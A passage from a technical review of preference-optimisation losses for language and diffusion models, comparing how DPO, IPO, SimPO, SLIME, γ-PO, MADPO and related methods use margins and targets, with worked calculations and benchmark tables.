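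These differences had little effect on the best achievable performance. Tang and colleagues varied β and the length of training in a controlled experiment, and performance rose and then fell in much the same way for all the losses, although the best β differed considerably between them. The losses also performed similarly on a summarisation task once β was tuned for each.

### Why IPO has a target

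Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because, when judges always prefer one response to another, the logistic loss is minimised only by an infinite gap between the two. The rejected response then gets a probability of zero, however strong the regularisation towards the reference model.

A small group of judges will often agree unanimously even when people in general don't. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time, and with only one judge the label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward model is regularised, which keeps it from reaching the infinite rewards that would fit the labels best. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

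IPO replaces the unbounded reward with a probability. It maximises the chance that the policy's response beats a response from the distribution that generated the data, minus τ × KL(π, π_ref), so τ has the role that β has in RLHF. To train on individual labels, it minimises (h − I/τ)², where I is 1 if the judge preferred the first response in the pair and 0 otherwise. Each comparison counts in both orders. With the preferred response first, the loss is (h − 1/τ)². Swapping the responses reverses the sign of h and sets I to 0, so the loss is h². The average is

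½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant, which leaves a squared target loss with a target of 1/(2τ). For τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should rise relative to the reference by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

When judges disagree, the opposing labels pull the best h below the target. If p is the share of judges who agree with the majority, the best h for a pair considered on its own is (2p − 1)/(2τ) under IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO. The table uses β = τ = 0.1.

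| Judges who agree | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

At 80% agreement, DPO raises the odds by a factor of about a million and IPO by a factor of 20. A larger β would shrink DPO's values in the first three rows but not in the last.

Azar and colleagues also prove that the IPO loss has exactly one minimum, provided that the data can contain every response the reference can produce. This result concerns stability in the sense of convergence. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted independently, which is not true of a neural network because the same weights affect many responses. Their experiments, on small problems with a few possible actions, supported the argument about overfitting.

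### Curvature and the distance to the best policy

A finite minimum helps only if training gets near it. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) bound KL(π*, π), the divergence between the best policy π* and a policy π whose loss is within ε of the minimum. They assume that π* minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the data cover the responses π* favours. The bound tightens as ε shrinks and as the curvature of the loss around its optimum increases.

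The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The curvature of the logistic loss at a gap Δ is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.105 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Widening a gap from 5 to 10 lowers the logistic loss by less than 0.007, so two policies with almost the same loss can differ greatly. A plain hinge loss consists of two straight lines, neither of which has any curvature.

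The losses (Δ − 1)² and (Δ − 5)² have the same curvature, so the benefit comes from the squared shape and not from the size of the target. The theorem therefore doesn't support margins in themselves. The policy π* also depends on the loss, so the theorem compares each method with its own ideal policy and doesn't rank those ideals.

In a small experiment on a summarisation benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss. Leaving the reference out of the score made the results slightly but consistently worse.

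### A hinge needs a margin to start learning

The original SLiC scores responses by their log-likelihood, without a reference model. It applies a hinge loss to the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses, and adds a supervised term that raises the likelihood of good responses. Tang and colleagues analyse a version that uses DPO's score and omits the supervised term.

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, considers a hinge loss in which the reference supplies the only margin:

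max(0, log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − log(π(y_w)/π(y_l))),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. This is just max(0, −h), a hinge with a margin of zero on h. Training normally starts from the reference, so h = 0 and the loss is already zero for every pair. The model has nothing to learn. Cho suggests that ordinary DPO also starts with a loss near zero, but that is wrong: it starts at log 2, or about 0.69, with a push of 0.5. The hinge version needs a positive margin to get any push at the start.

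With a margin of m on βh, the loss is zero once

log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) ≥ m/β + log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l).

Suppose m/β = 10. If the reference makes the rejected response e¹² times as likely as the preferred one, the model can meet the margin while still making it e² times as likely. If the reference instead makes the preferred response e¹² times as likely, the model has to raise that ratio to e²². Cho objects that training therefore pushes the model hardest on pairs that the reference already ordered correctly. Meeting a fixed margin relative to the reference guarantees the right order only if m/β is larger than the log-ratio by which the reference favours the rejected response.

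### SimPO's margin per token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found many such pairs after training with DPO. Among the training pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood in almost half. They therefore dropped the reference and used as their score

(β/|y|) × log π(y),

where |y| is the number of tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model writes. The loss is the shifted logistic loss with a margin of γ.

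Dividing the total log-probability by length matters because every extra token lowers the total. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a total of −100, while one of 200 tokens with an average of −0.8 has a total of −160. If the longer response is preferred, training on totals has to raise its probability a great deal before the two totals are equal. Without the division, Meng and colleagues' model wrote long, repetitive text.

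In SimPO, let d be the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the loss with respect to d has magnitude β × σ(γ − βd), which falls to half its maximum at d = γ/β. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, so γ/β lies between 0.2 and 0.75. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient halves at d = 0.5, where the typical token of the preferred response is 65% more likely than that of the rejected one. If both responses have 100 tokens, the preferred response is then e⁵⁰ times as likely as the rejected one. IPO's factor of e⁵ is much smaller, but it measures a change from the reference model.

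β and γ have to be tuned together. Raising β from 2 to 2.5 with γ = 1 sharpens the loss, but it also reduces the margin by moving the halfway point from 0.5 to 0.4. Raising both by the same factor keeps the halfway point in place and brings the loss closer to a hinge. The loss still has no finite minimiser on consistently ordered pairs, unlike the loss in *ξ-DPO*, which measures the distance to a target.

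### What γ adds

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with γ = 0 on two versions of Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For the "Base" version, they fine-tuned the raw model and then trained it on an existing set of comparisons. For the "Instruct" version, they started with the developer's instruction-tuned model and trained it on pairs of its own responses, which a separate model had ranked. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against a version of GPT-4, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts.

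| Version and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Base, SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base, SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Instruct, DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Instruct, SimPO with γ = 0 | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |
| Instruct, SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

On the Base version, the margin accounts for 4.7 of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO in the length-controlled score. On the Instruct version, it accounts for only 1.2 of 5.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of roughly 1.6 points for a single win rate on 805 prompts. Removing the division by length lowered the scores far more, to 11.9 on Base and 19.1 on Instruct.

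Meng and colleagues then varied γ on the Base version. As γ increased, the model scored more held-out pairs in the right order, but the win rate rose at first and then fell as the writing got worse. Accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing γ. Larger margins also made the score gaps between responses vary more and lowered the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses.

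The same paper compares SimPO with the other losses, after tuning each method. Across the two Mistral versions and two similar versions of Llama 3, DPO beat IPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points in the length-controlled score. IPO and DPO score responses in the same way, so this is a fairly direct test of the loss, and the finite target did not help. This result contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' result on summarisation. Together with the near-ties in Tang and colleagues' experiments, it suggests that which of the two does better depends on the task and the tuning. SLiC came behind DPO in all four cases, though it also scores responses differently.

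### Over-optimisation, offline and online

All these methods are *offline*, meaning that they train on a fixed set of responses. They can still *over-optimise*, which means that training keeps improving the objective while the responses get worse. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) describe a 2024 comparison of several direct methods by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues. Once the policy had moved far enough from its reference, IPO deteriorated in much the same way as DPO and RLHF. This happened in models of different sizes, even though IPO's target limits the gap on each training pair, which ought to help.

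Çağatan and Akgün tested how the margin and the learning rate interact by training a small model, Pythia 1B, to summarise posts, using SimPO with several values of γ. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, every run over-optimised and a larger margin made the problem worse, so a margin in this form can destabilise training. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well and a suitable margin helped. This fits the earlier calculation that, at large gaps, a margin of 2 acts like a learning rate about 7 times as large, which is more than the fivefold difference between these two learning rates.

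Çağatan and Akgün ran their main experiments *online*, with the model writing new responses during training. SimPO needs ready-made pairs, so they tested its closest online counterpart, which maximises a learned reward plus an entropy bonus and has no margin. The two methods are related through the RLHF objective. If we replace its KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy is proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives α log π(y) plus a constant, which is SimPO's score before the division by length. Çağatan and Akgün describe the division and the margin as practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

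Training with an entropy bonus was fragile. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised, whereas training with a KL penalty was stable. At 10⁻⁷ the smallest model improved, but it improved as much without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion model never beat its starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus rewards the policy for making responses less likely and so has no restoring effect.

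They suggest that fixed data and a fixed margin partly replace the reference model in offline SimPO training. They show that the reference model's log-ratio between the two responses, averaged over each batch, stays within a fairly narrow range during DPO training, so it behaves much like a constant. The online runs can't confirm this because they changed the data, the objective and the margin at once. Each setting also used only one random seed.

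### When both likelihoods fall

The loss in every method above, apart from SLiC's supervised term, depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. A model can widen that gap even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. For IPO with τ = 0.1, suppose training makes the preferred response e² (about seven) times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one e⁷ times less likely. The gap h is then exactly 5, so the loss is zero even though the model is less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability goes to other responses, which people may never have judged.

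The gradients show when this happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods with respect to the model's weights. A small step on one pair moves the weights along g_w − g_l. To first order, the log-likelihoods change in proportion to

- preferred response: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
- rejected response: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖².

With g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (3, 1), the preferred response changes by 2 − 4 = −2 and the rejected one by 4 − 10 = −6. The gap widens by 4, but both responses become less likely. In general, the preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². This is a particular risk when the two responses share much of their wording, because a change that makes one less likely tends to do the same to the other.

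A margin affects how large this step is and when the steps stop. For a single pair, it doesn't change the step's direction, so no choice of m can prevent the fall. Comparing with a reference can't prevent it either, because h stays the same when both log-ratios drop by the same amount. A larger margin can make the fall worse because the steps continue for longer. This is consistent with the lower likelihoods that Meng and colleagues saw at high γ, and with the extreme drops in likelihood that accompanied over-optimisation in Çağatan and Akgün's SimPO runs.

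### SLIME's separate terms for each response

*SLIME* adds two terms that depend on one response at a time. The first, −0.1 × log π(y_w), is ordinary supervised training on the preferred response, much like the extra term in SLiC. The second penalises very low probabilities for individual tokens in the rejected response, on the grounds that a rejected answer may still contain good grammar and sound reasoning. For a token with probability q, the penalty is

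0.1 × [log(1 + exp(−log q − 1.25))]^2.5.

It is about 0.004 for q = 0.9, 0.04 for q = 0.29 and 2.1 for q = 0.01. The third part of the loss, the hinge multiplied by a sigmoid, stops widening the gap once the gap reaches 1.5.

The supervised term is weak while the model is separating the pair. At a gap of zero, the margin part has a push of about 1.2, twelve times the 0.1 from the supervised term. In the example with two gradients, the preferred response would still become less likely. Once the gap reaches 1.5, the margin part vanishes and the supervised term continues to raise the preferred response's probability. The supervised term can therefore reverse the earlier drop under the hard cut-off, which the shifted logistic loss would not allow.

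The experiments trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10, the full method scored higher than DPO and SimPO on all three. On Arena-Hard, it scored highest on two of the models, but on Llama 3.2 it scored 9.7 and DPO scored 11.1. The ablations used Gemma 3.

| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
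| Without the supervised term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the penalty on rejected tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin (sigmoid) | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin (hinge) | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Removing the supervised term lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, and removing the hard margin lowered them the least. Each run used a single seed, and the Arena-Hard scores have error bars of about ±1 point, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

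SimPO did very badly in some of these comparisons. For example, Gemma 3's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 before preference training to 0.7 after it. *SLIME* presents this as evidence that SimPO had unlearned good responses, but doesn't report the likelihoods that would show it. The SimPO runs also used γ = 0.2 for every model, which is below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, so poor tuning could partly explain the results.

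### Maximum-margin learning returns in image models

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) returns to the requirement from inverse reinforcement learning that the expert should earn more reward than the learner. Its method, Diffusion-DRO, trains *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to create an image. The "expert" is a set of good images, and the alternatives are images that the model generates during training, so no one has to compare images in pairs.

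Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding a reward and finding the best policy for it. Wu and colleagues remove the second step by writing the reward as β log(p/p_ref), as DPO does. Here p is the probability that a second diffusion model gives to the whole sequence of denoising steps. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for this reward is the second model, so training the reward model also trains the policy.

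For an expert image with known noise added, the reward then reduces to the reference's squared error in predicting that noise minus the squared error of the model being trained. The reward is positive when the model predicts the noise more accurately than the reference. For generated images, the calculation replaces the known noise with the noise predicted by the copy of the model that generated them.

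Simply maximising the gap Δ between the two rewards would be a supremum loss. Wu and colleagues clip it to max(c, −Δ), which equals

c + max(0, −c − Δ).

Apart from the constant, this is a hinge loss with a margin of −c, so it requires a positive gap only if c is negative. They introduced the clip because the copy that generates the alternatives is updated only at intervals, and between updates the reward model could otherwise overfit to telling the expert apart from one outdated policy. Updating the copy very often would leave the reward model too little time to learn the difference. Abbeel and Ng avoided overfitting to a single policy by keeping every past policy on their list.

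Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 500 images that ranked highest on an automatic measure of human preference. In a user study, people preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's in 75% of comparisons. They also preferred them in 57% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on the same 500 images and then trained with a diffusion version of DPO.

Diffusion-DRO also outperformed plain supervised fine-tuning on the expert images by three of the four automatic measures, for several sizes of training set. Wu and colleagues credit their ranking loss, particularly its use of generated images as negative examples, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. The comparison doesn't show how much the clip adds; measuring that would take a run with the same negative examples but no clip.

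## One margin for every pair: preference strength, noise and direct comparisons

SimPO's γ and Diffusion-DRO's clip are each a single number for the whole training set, so each sets the same requirement however strong the preference is. Almost everyone may prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, but people may be almost evenly divided between two correct answers.

### What each loss learns from a majority

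Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A to response B, and the model can choose the gap Δ between them freely. If f is the loss for one comparison, the average loss over the judges is

0.7 × f(Δ) + 0.3 × f(−Δ).

For the hinge loss with m = 1, this equals 1 − 0.4Δ for gaps between −1 and 1 and rises beyond 1, so the best gap is 1. The table gives the best gap for each loss at four majority sizes.

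| Judges who prefer A | Logistic | Shifted logistic, m = 2 | Hinge, m = 1 | Squared target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.1m |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.31 | 1 | 0.4m |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.08 | 1 | 0.8m |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.59 | 1 | 0.98m |

The logistic loss reproduces the judges' percentages. For a pair with 70% agreement, it learns a gap of 0.85, and σ(0.85) is 70%. With a margin of m = 2, the shifted logistic loss widens that gap to 2.31, which corresponds to 91% agreement, and it inflates a 55% majority to 69%. For large majorities, the shift adds almost the whole margin to the gap. For near-even splits, it multiplies the gap by about (1 + exp(m))/2, or 4.2 here, so the weakest preferences grow the most in proportion.

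These differences affect the policy. Suppose a reference policy is equally likely to write A or B, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy then chooses A over B 70% of the time with the logistic reward and 91% of the time with the shifted one.

The hinge loss discards all information about preference strength. It also lets a single judge reverse the result of a close vote by a wide margin. If 51 of 101 judges prefer A, the gap that minimises the hinge loss with a margin of 1 is 1, but if one of them changes sides, it becomes −1. The logistic gap only moves from 0.02 to −0.02. If stability means that changing one data point has little effect, a larger margin m makes the hinge loss less stable here, because the jump is 2m. The stability theorem for hinge losses rules out such jumps only because it assumes a norm penalty.

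Most datasets contain one label per pair, so no single pair has a 70% majority. The calculation still applies roughly when a model cannot distinguish similar pairs, because it must give them similar gaps, and their labels together act like several labels for one pair. A model that can memorise every pair does not have to give similar pairs similar gaps.

### When low loss guarantees the right order

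All four losses put A above B in every row of the table, provided the hinge and squared losses have a positive margin. With unlimited data and freely chosen gaps, they therefore order a pair correctly, even where they get the strength of the preference wrong.

A neural network's scores usually change gradually with its input, so nearly identical behaviours get nearly identical scores, which limits the gap between them. If a score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and behaviours A and B are 0.01 apart, their gap can't exceed 0.02. Even if every judge prefers A, the lowest possible logistic loss is 0.683, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 0.703. A network within 0.02 of the lowest loss could therefore have the order wrong, and the difference in loss is even smaller for closer pairs.

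Low loss therefore guarantees few misordered pairs only if the behaviours in each pair are separated by some minimum amount. This *separating margin* is a property of the data and the network, and raising m in the loss cannot create it. Under the shifted logistic loss, a larger m at most doubles the difference in loss between the two orders, from 0.02 to 0.04. Under the hinge loss, the difference is 0.04 for every margin of 0.02 or more. The argument supports collecting comparisons between clearly different behaviours, but it doesn't show that a margin in the loss makes training steadier.

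### Ratings as margins in reward models

One remedy for a uniform margin is to ask people how strongly they prefer a response. Chittepu and colleagues report that Meta did this for the language model Llama 2 in 2023. The reward model's loss subtracted a margin that depended on the annotator's rating, which made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to separate. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024 because its benefit had diminished as the preference data grew.

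*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) uses the rating as a weight instead of a margin, so the loss becomes m × log(1 + exp(−Δ)). According to Chittepu and colleagues, this scaled loss outperformed Llama 2's margin loss. The weight makes a strongly preferred pair count for more early on, but the margin keeps widening the gap for longer. With m = 3 and a gap of 0, the gradient has size 0.95 for the margin and 1.5 for the weight. At a gap of 5, it is still 0.12 for the margin but only 0.02 for the weight. If judges split 70 to 30 and all give the same rating, the weight also leaves the best gap unchanged at 0.85.

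Annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent ratings, because they use the scale differently. Other methods take the margin from models instead. For example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* averages the reward difference over several reward models. This avoids the rating scale but depends on the accuracy of those models.

### A margin of 1 against no margin

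Chittepu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a fixed margin in DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3b on about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which other language models scored the responses. They treated the difference between two responses' scores as the true strength of the preference. They compared plain DPO, DPO with a fixed margin of 1, DPO with margins equal to the true strengths, and the scaled loss.

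They also tested margins inferred from comparisons between preferences. An annotator decides which of two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, is stronger. The model's gap on the weaker one then becomes the margin for the stronger one. The *random* version draws the two preferences at random. In the *iterative* version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one.

The table gives averages over six seeds. RewardBench tests how well a model ranks responses. The reward model UltraRM judged the comparisons against plain DPO, and the last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

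| Loss | Held-out accuracy | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| True margins | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| True strengths as weights | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Inferred margins, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Inferred margins, random | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

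The fixed margin made almost no difference except in the comparisons with plain DPO, and that gain may be specific to the judge, UltraRM. UltraRM was trained on the same dataset as the models being compared, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the prompts in a check. AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, did not confirm the gain.

The fixed margin's confidence intervals were slightly wider than plain DPO's for accuracy (±0.28 against ±0.18), RewardBench (±0.29 against ±0.21) and AlpacaEval 2 (±1.04 against ±0.74). Six seeds are too few to conclude that the margin increased variation between runs, but these results don't support the claim that the margin reduced it.

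The margin also did not change how well the model captured preference strength. The correlation between learned gaps and true strengths was 0.29 with and without it, and 0.34 with true margins. The inflated gaps in the first table describe fully trained scores with repeated votes, whereas this experiment made a single pass through the data. At a gap of 0, where training starts, a margin of 1 raises the gradient size for every pair from 0.50 to 0.73. The AdamW optimiser largely compensates for a uniform change in gradient size, which may explain why the margin had so little effect.

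Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8b, a larger model. Accuracy was 69% with and without the fixed margin, and the model trained with the fixed margin beat plain DPO in 55% of direct comparisons. The model trained with true margins won 59%, and the one trained with random inferred margins won 63%. These results have no confidence intervals.

### A smaller dataset and a drop in accuracy

In a more realistic test, Chittepu and colleagues used 5,000 of the comparisons and asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two preferences was stronger. The comparisons themselves kept their original labels. With less data, the fixed margin lowered accuracy.

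| Loss | Held-out accuracy | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | – | 7.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 61.5% | 53.1% | 8.4% |
| True margins | 61.3% | 56.9% | 10.4% |
| True strengths as weights | 64.0% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Inferred margins, random | 63.0% | 62.2% | 11.1% |

True margins lowered accuracy as much as a single fixed margin did, so using the same margin for every pair does not explain the loss. Policies trained with either kind of margin still won more than half of the contests. Using the preference strengths as weights gave the best accuracy but almost no gain in the contests. As in SimPO's ablation, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the writing. A loss that produces a good reward model, such as the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, may therefore not be the best for training a policy directly.

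### What the inferred margins add

Inferred margins performed best, but they create a problem that fixed margins do not. The model's own gaps set the margins, so when the gap on a weaker preference grows, the gap required for a stronger one grows too. Chittepu and colleagues had to treat the margin as a constant when computing gradients, because the model could otherwise have reduced the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They still needed the clipping and slow updates described earlier to keep training stable. They clipped the margins at 0 and 10. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 is a difference of 100 in log-ratio, so the clipping prevents the margins from exploding but still allows large gaps.

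The random version changes more than the margin. It has two training examples for each original comparison, and each example trains on the stronger of two randomly drawn preferences. The strongest preferences are therefore trained on about four times each, middling ones about twice and the weakest almost never, so the benefit could come partly from leaving out weak preferences. The scaled loss also emphasises strong preferences and won only 53.7% of its contests, which suggests that the margin matters too, but separating the two effects would require a run with the same sampling and no margin.

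The iterative version, which gives weak preferences an equal share, got 80% of the held-out pairs right. Its gain in accuracy came from weak preferences, and it lost some accuracy on strong ones. Its responses were worse than the random version's, and Chittepu and colleagues suspect this was because it overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

Some of the random version's advantage also comes from longer training. When the other methods made two passes through the data to match its number of examples, the fixed margin's win rate rose from 54.9% to 57.6%, cutting the random version's lead from 7.5 points to 4.8. The win rate with true margins fell to 56.1%, and accuracy dropped for every method.

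The amount of training mattered even more in a test with 7,500 comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues highlight that random inferred margins won 77% in this test, against 60% for true margins. But the 77% required at least four training examples per comparison, while the other methods had one. With one example per comparison, inferred margins won 57%, below the 60% for true margins and close to the 56% for a fixed margin.

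### A bound that depends on every margin

Chittepu and colleagues also prove a bound for linear rewards with a separate margin mᵢ for each of n pairs. Suppose the weights have a length of at most Λ and the feature differences a length of at most R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new pairs in the wrong order is at most

(average shifted logistic loss)/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) × √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

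If every margin equals m, the middle term is 2ΛR/(m√n). A larger margin shrinks this term but raises the first one, the same trade-off as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound. When every gap equals its margin, the first term is 1, so the bound is uninformative. To bring the first term down to 0.1, the gaps would have to exceed their margins by about 2.6.

Very small margins can dominate the middle term. Among 60,000 pairs with a margin of 1, changing a single margin to 0.001 makes the term about four times as large. Chittepu and colleagues use this to explain why the random version does better outside its training data, since that data seldom includes weak preferences with small margins. They present the theorem as intuition, which seems right because it does not closely describe their method. The theorem treats the margins as part of the data, but the method computes them from the changing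 model. The clip also allows margins of zero, for which the bound is infinite.

### Raising the margin for clear preferences

A model's gaps can also set the margins without extra labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce γ-PO, which raises the margin for pairs with large gaps and lowers it for those with small gaps. They regard small gaps as a sign of ambiguous or wrong labels, and in one of their training sets most pairs had gaps near zero.

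For each batch, γ-PO chooses margins γᵢ that minimise the shifted logistic loss plus a penalty, τ × KL. The penalty measures how unevenly the batch's total margin is divided among its pairs. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most for pairs with small gaps, so their share of the total shrinks and the share of pairs with large gaps grows. The penalty keeps the margins within a moderate range.

The correction is also moderate. With a fixed margin of 1, an ambiguous pair with a gap of 0 gets a push of 0.73, and a clear pair with a gap of 3 gets 0.12. If γ-PO changes the two margins to 0.5 and 1.5, the pushes become 0.62 and 0.18. The ambiguous pair still has more than three times the influence of the clear one.

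Sun and colleagues describe this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, and derive a formula for the equivalent smoothing rate ε by equating the values of the two losses. This gives a negative rate for exactly the pairs whose margin γ-PO lowers. With a gap of 1, a fixed margin of 1 and an adapted margin of 0.9, ε is about −0.035, which cannot be a probability. Their interpretation works better if we equate the losses' slopes instead. Lowering the margin to 0.9 reduces the push from 0.50 to 0.475, as smoothing with ε = 0.018 would.

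They applied γ-PO to SimPO and trained four models on pairs of the models' own responses, which a separate reward model had ranked. The experiment compares adaptive margins with SimPO's tuned fixed margin.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | AlpacaEval 2: with γ-PO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Arena-Hard: with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 54.3 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral, 7B | 29.3 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 |
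| Gemma 2, 9B | 70.9 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 33.3 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 64.8 |

All eight scores improved. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores shown here each have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and only Qwen's gain is large by comparison. The Arena-Hard gains for Llama, Gemma and Qwen are more convincing. The 4.4% improvement that Sun and colleagues report is the average relative gain over the best competing method on each of twelve scores, not a gain in points. The method added only 0.5% to SimPO's training time, but it needs one more setting, τ, which they tuned.

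### Or raising the signal for weak ones

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) instead strengthens the signal from weak preferences. Rho argues that obvious preferences encourage overfitting, while subtle ones contain information that DPO learns too slowly.

The method, MADPO, first trains an ordinary reward model and takes its gap h as the strength of each preference. It then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

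σ(c × h)/σ(h),

where c is above 1 when h is below a chosen threshold and below 1 when h is above it. If the reward model is accurate, a share σ(h) of judges prefer A. After the weighting, votes for A count as σ(ch) and votes for B as σ(−ch), so the best gap becomes ch instead of h. With c = 2, a 70% majority has a target of 1.69 instead of 0.85, as if 84% of judges had agreed. MADPO thus inflates weak preferences on purpose, as the shifted logistic loss does for all of them.

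The gaps for strong preferences should shrink in the same way, but a safeguard limits this. The weight would become extremely large for labels that the reward model strongly contradicts, so Rho sets it to 1 for those labels. As a result, votes for the less popular response have too little weight to reduce the gap much. With c = 0.5, a gap of 3 above the threshold shrinks to 2.85 instead of 1.5. If a pair has only one label, the weight changes how fast its gap grows but does not give it a finite target.

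Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model. The main comparison was with β-DPO, which uses a larger β for batches with larger average gaps. MADPO's win rate was higher than β-DPO's by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures and by 11.3% when sampling was much more random. MADPO also beat plain DPO and IPO. Most of the improvement came from strengthening weak preferences. Damping strong ones helped mainly when the model always chose its most probable next token, which fits the calculation, where the damping is slight.

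Rho argues that IPO's single target already does some of this, because it raises the gap for weak preferences and lowers it for strong ones. That is true when all the labels for a pair agree, but when they reflect real disagreement, IPO lowers the gap for both weak and strong preferences. For a 55% majority and a target of 0.5 on the scaled gap, the gap that minimises IPO's loss is 0.05, well below the 0.20 that corresponds to 55% agreement.

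γ-PO and MADPO emphasise opposite ends of the data, yet both have beaten β-DPO. Sun and colleagues found that γ-PO applied to DPO had a higher average score than β-DPO on three of four models. One way to reconcile the results is to ask what a weak preference contains. If the true gap is 0.2, a single judge picks the less popular response 45% of the time, compared with 5% for a gap of 3. Emphasising weak preferences therefore helps only if there are enough of them for the errors to average out, or if a reliable reward model can identify the errors. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same task, so it is unclear which emphasis is the better default.

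### A bounded margin for simulated robots

In control tasks, the clearest evidence for a common target comes from *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which regularises with label smoothing and a penalty on the policy, as SEER does. The smoothing, which STAR calls margin regularisation, sets a target for the difference in total reward between two clips, not for the reward of a single step or the gap between action values.

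Bai and colleagues removed each regulariser separately on three tasks. One, Cheetah Run, is a running task scored by return, and the other two are robot-arm tasks scored by success rate.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regularisers | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without the smoothed labels | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the policy regulariser | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
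| Neither | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

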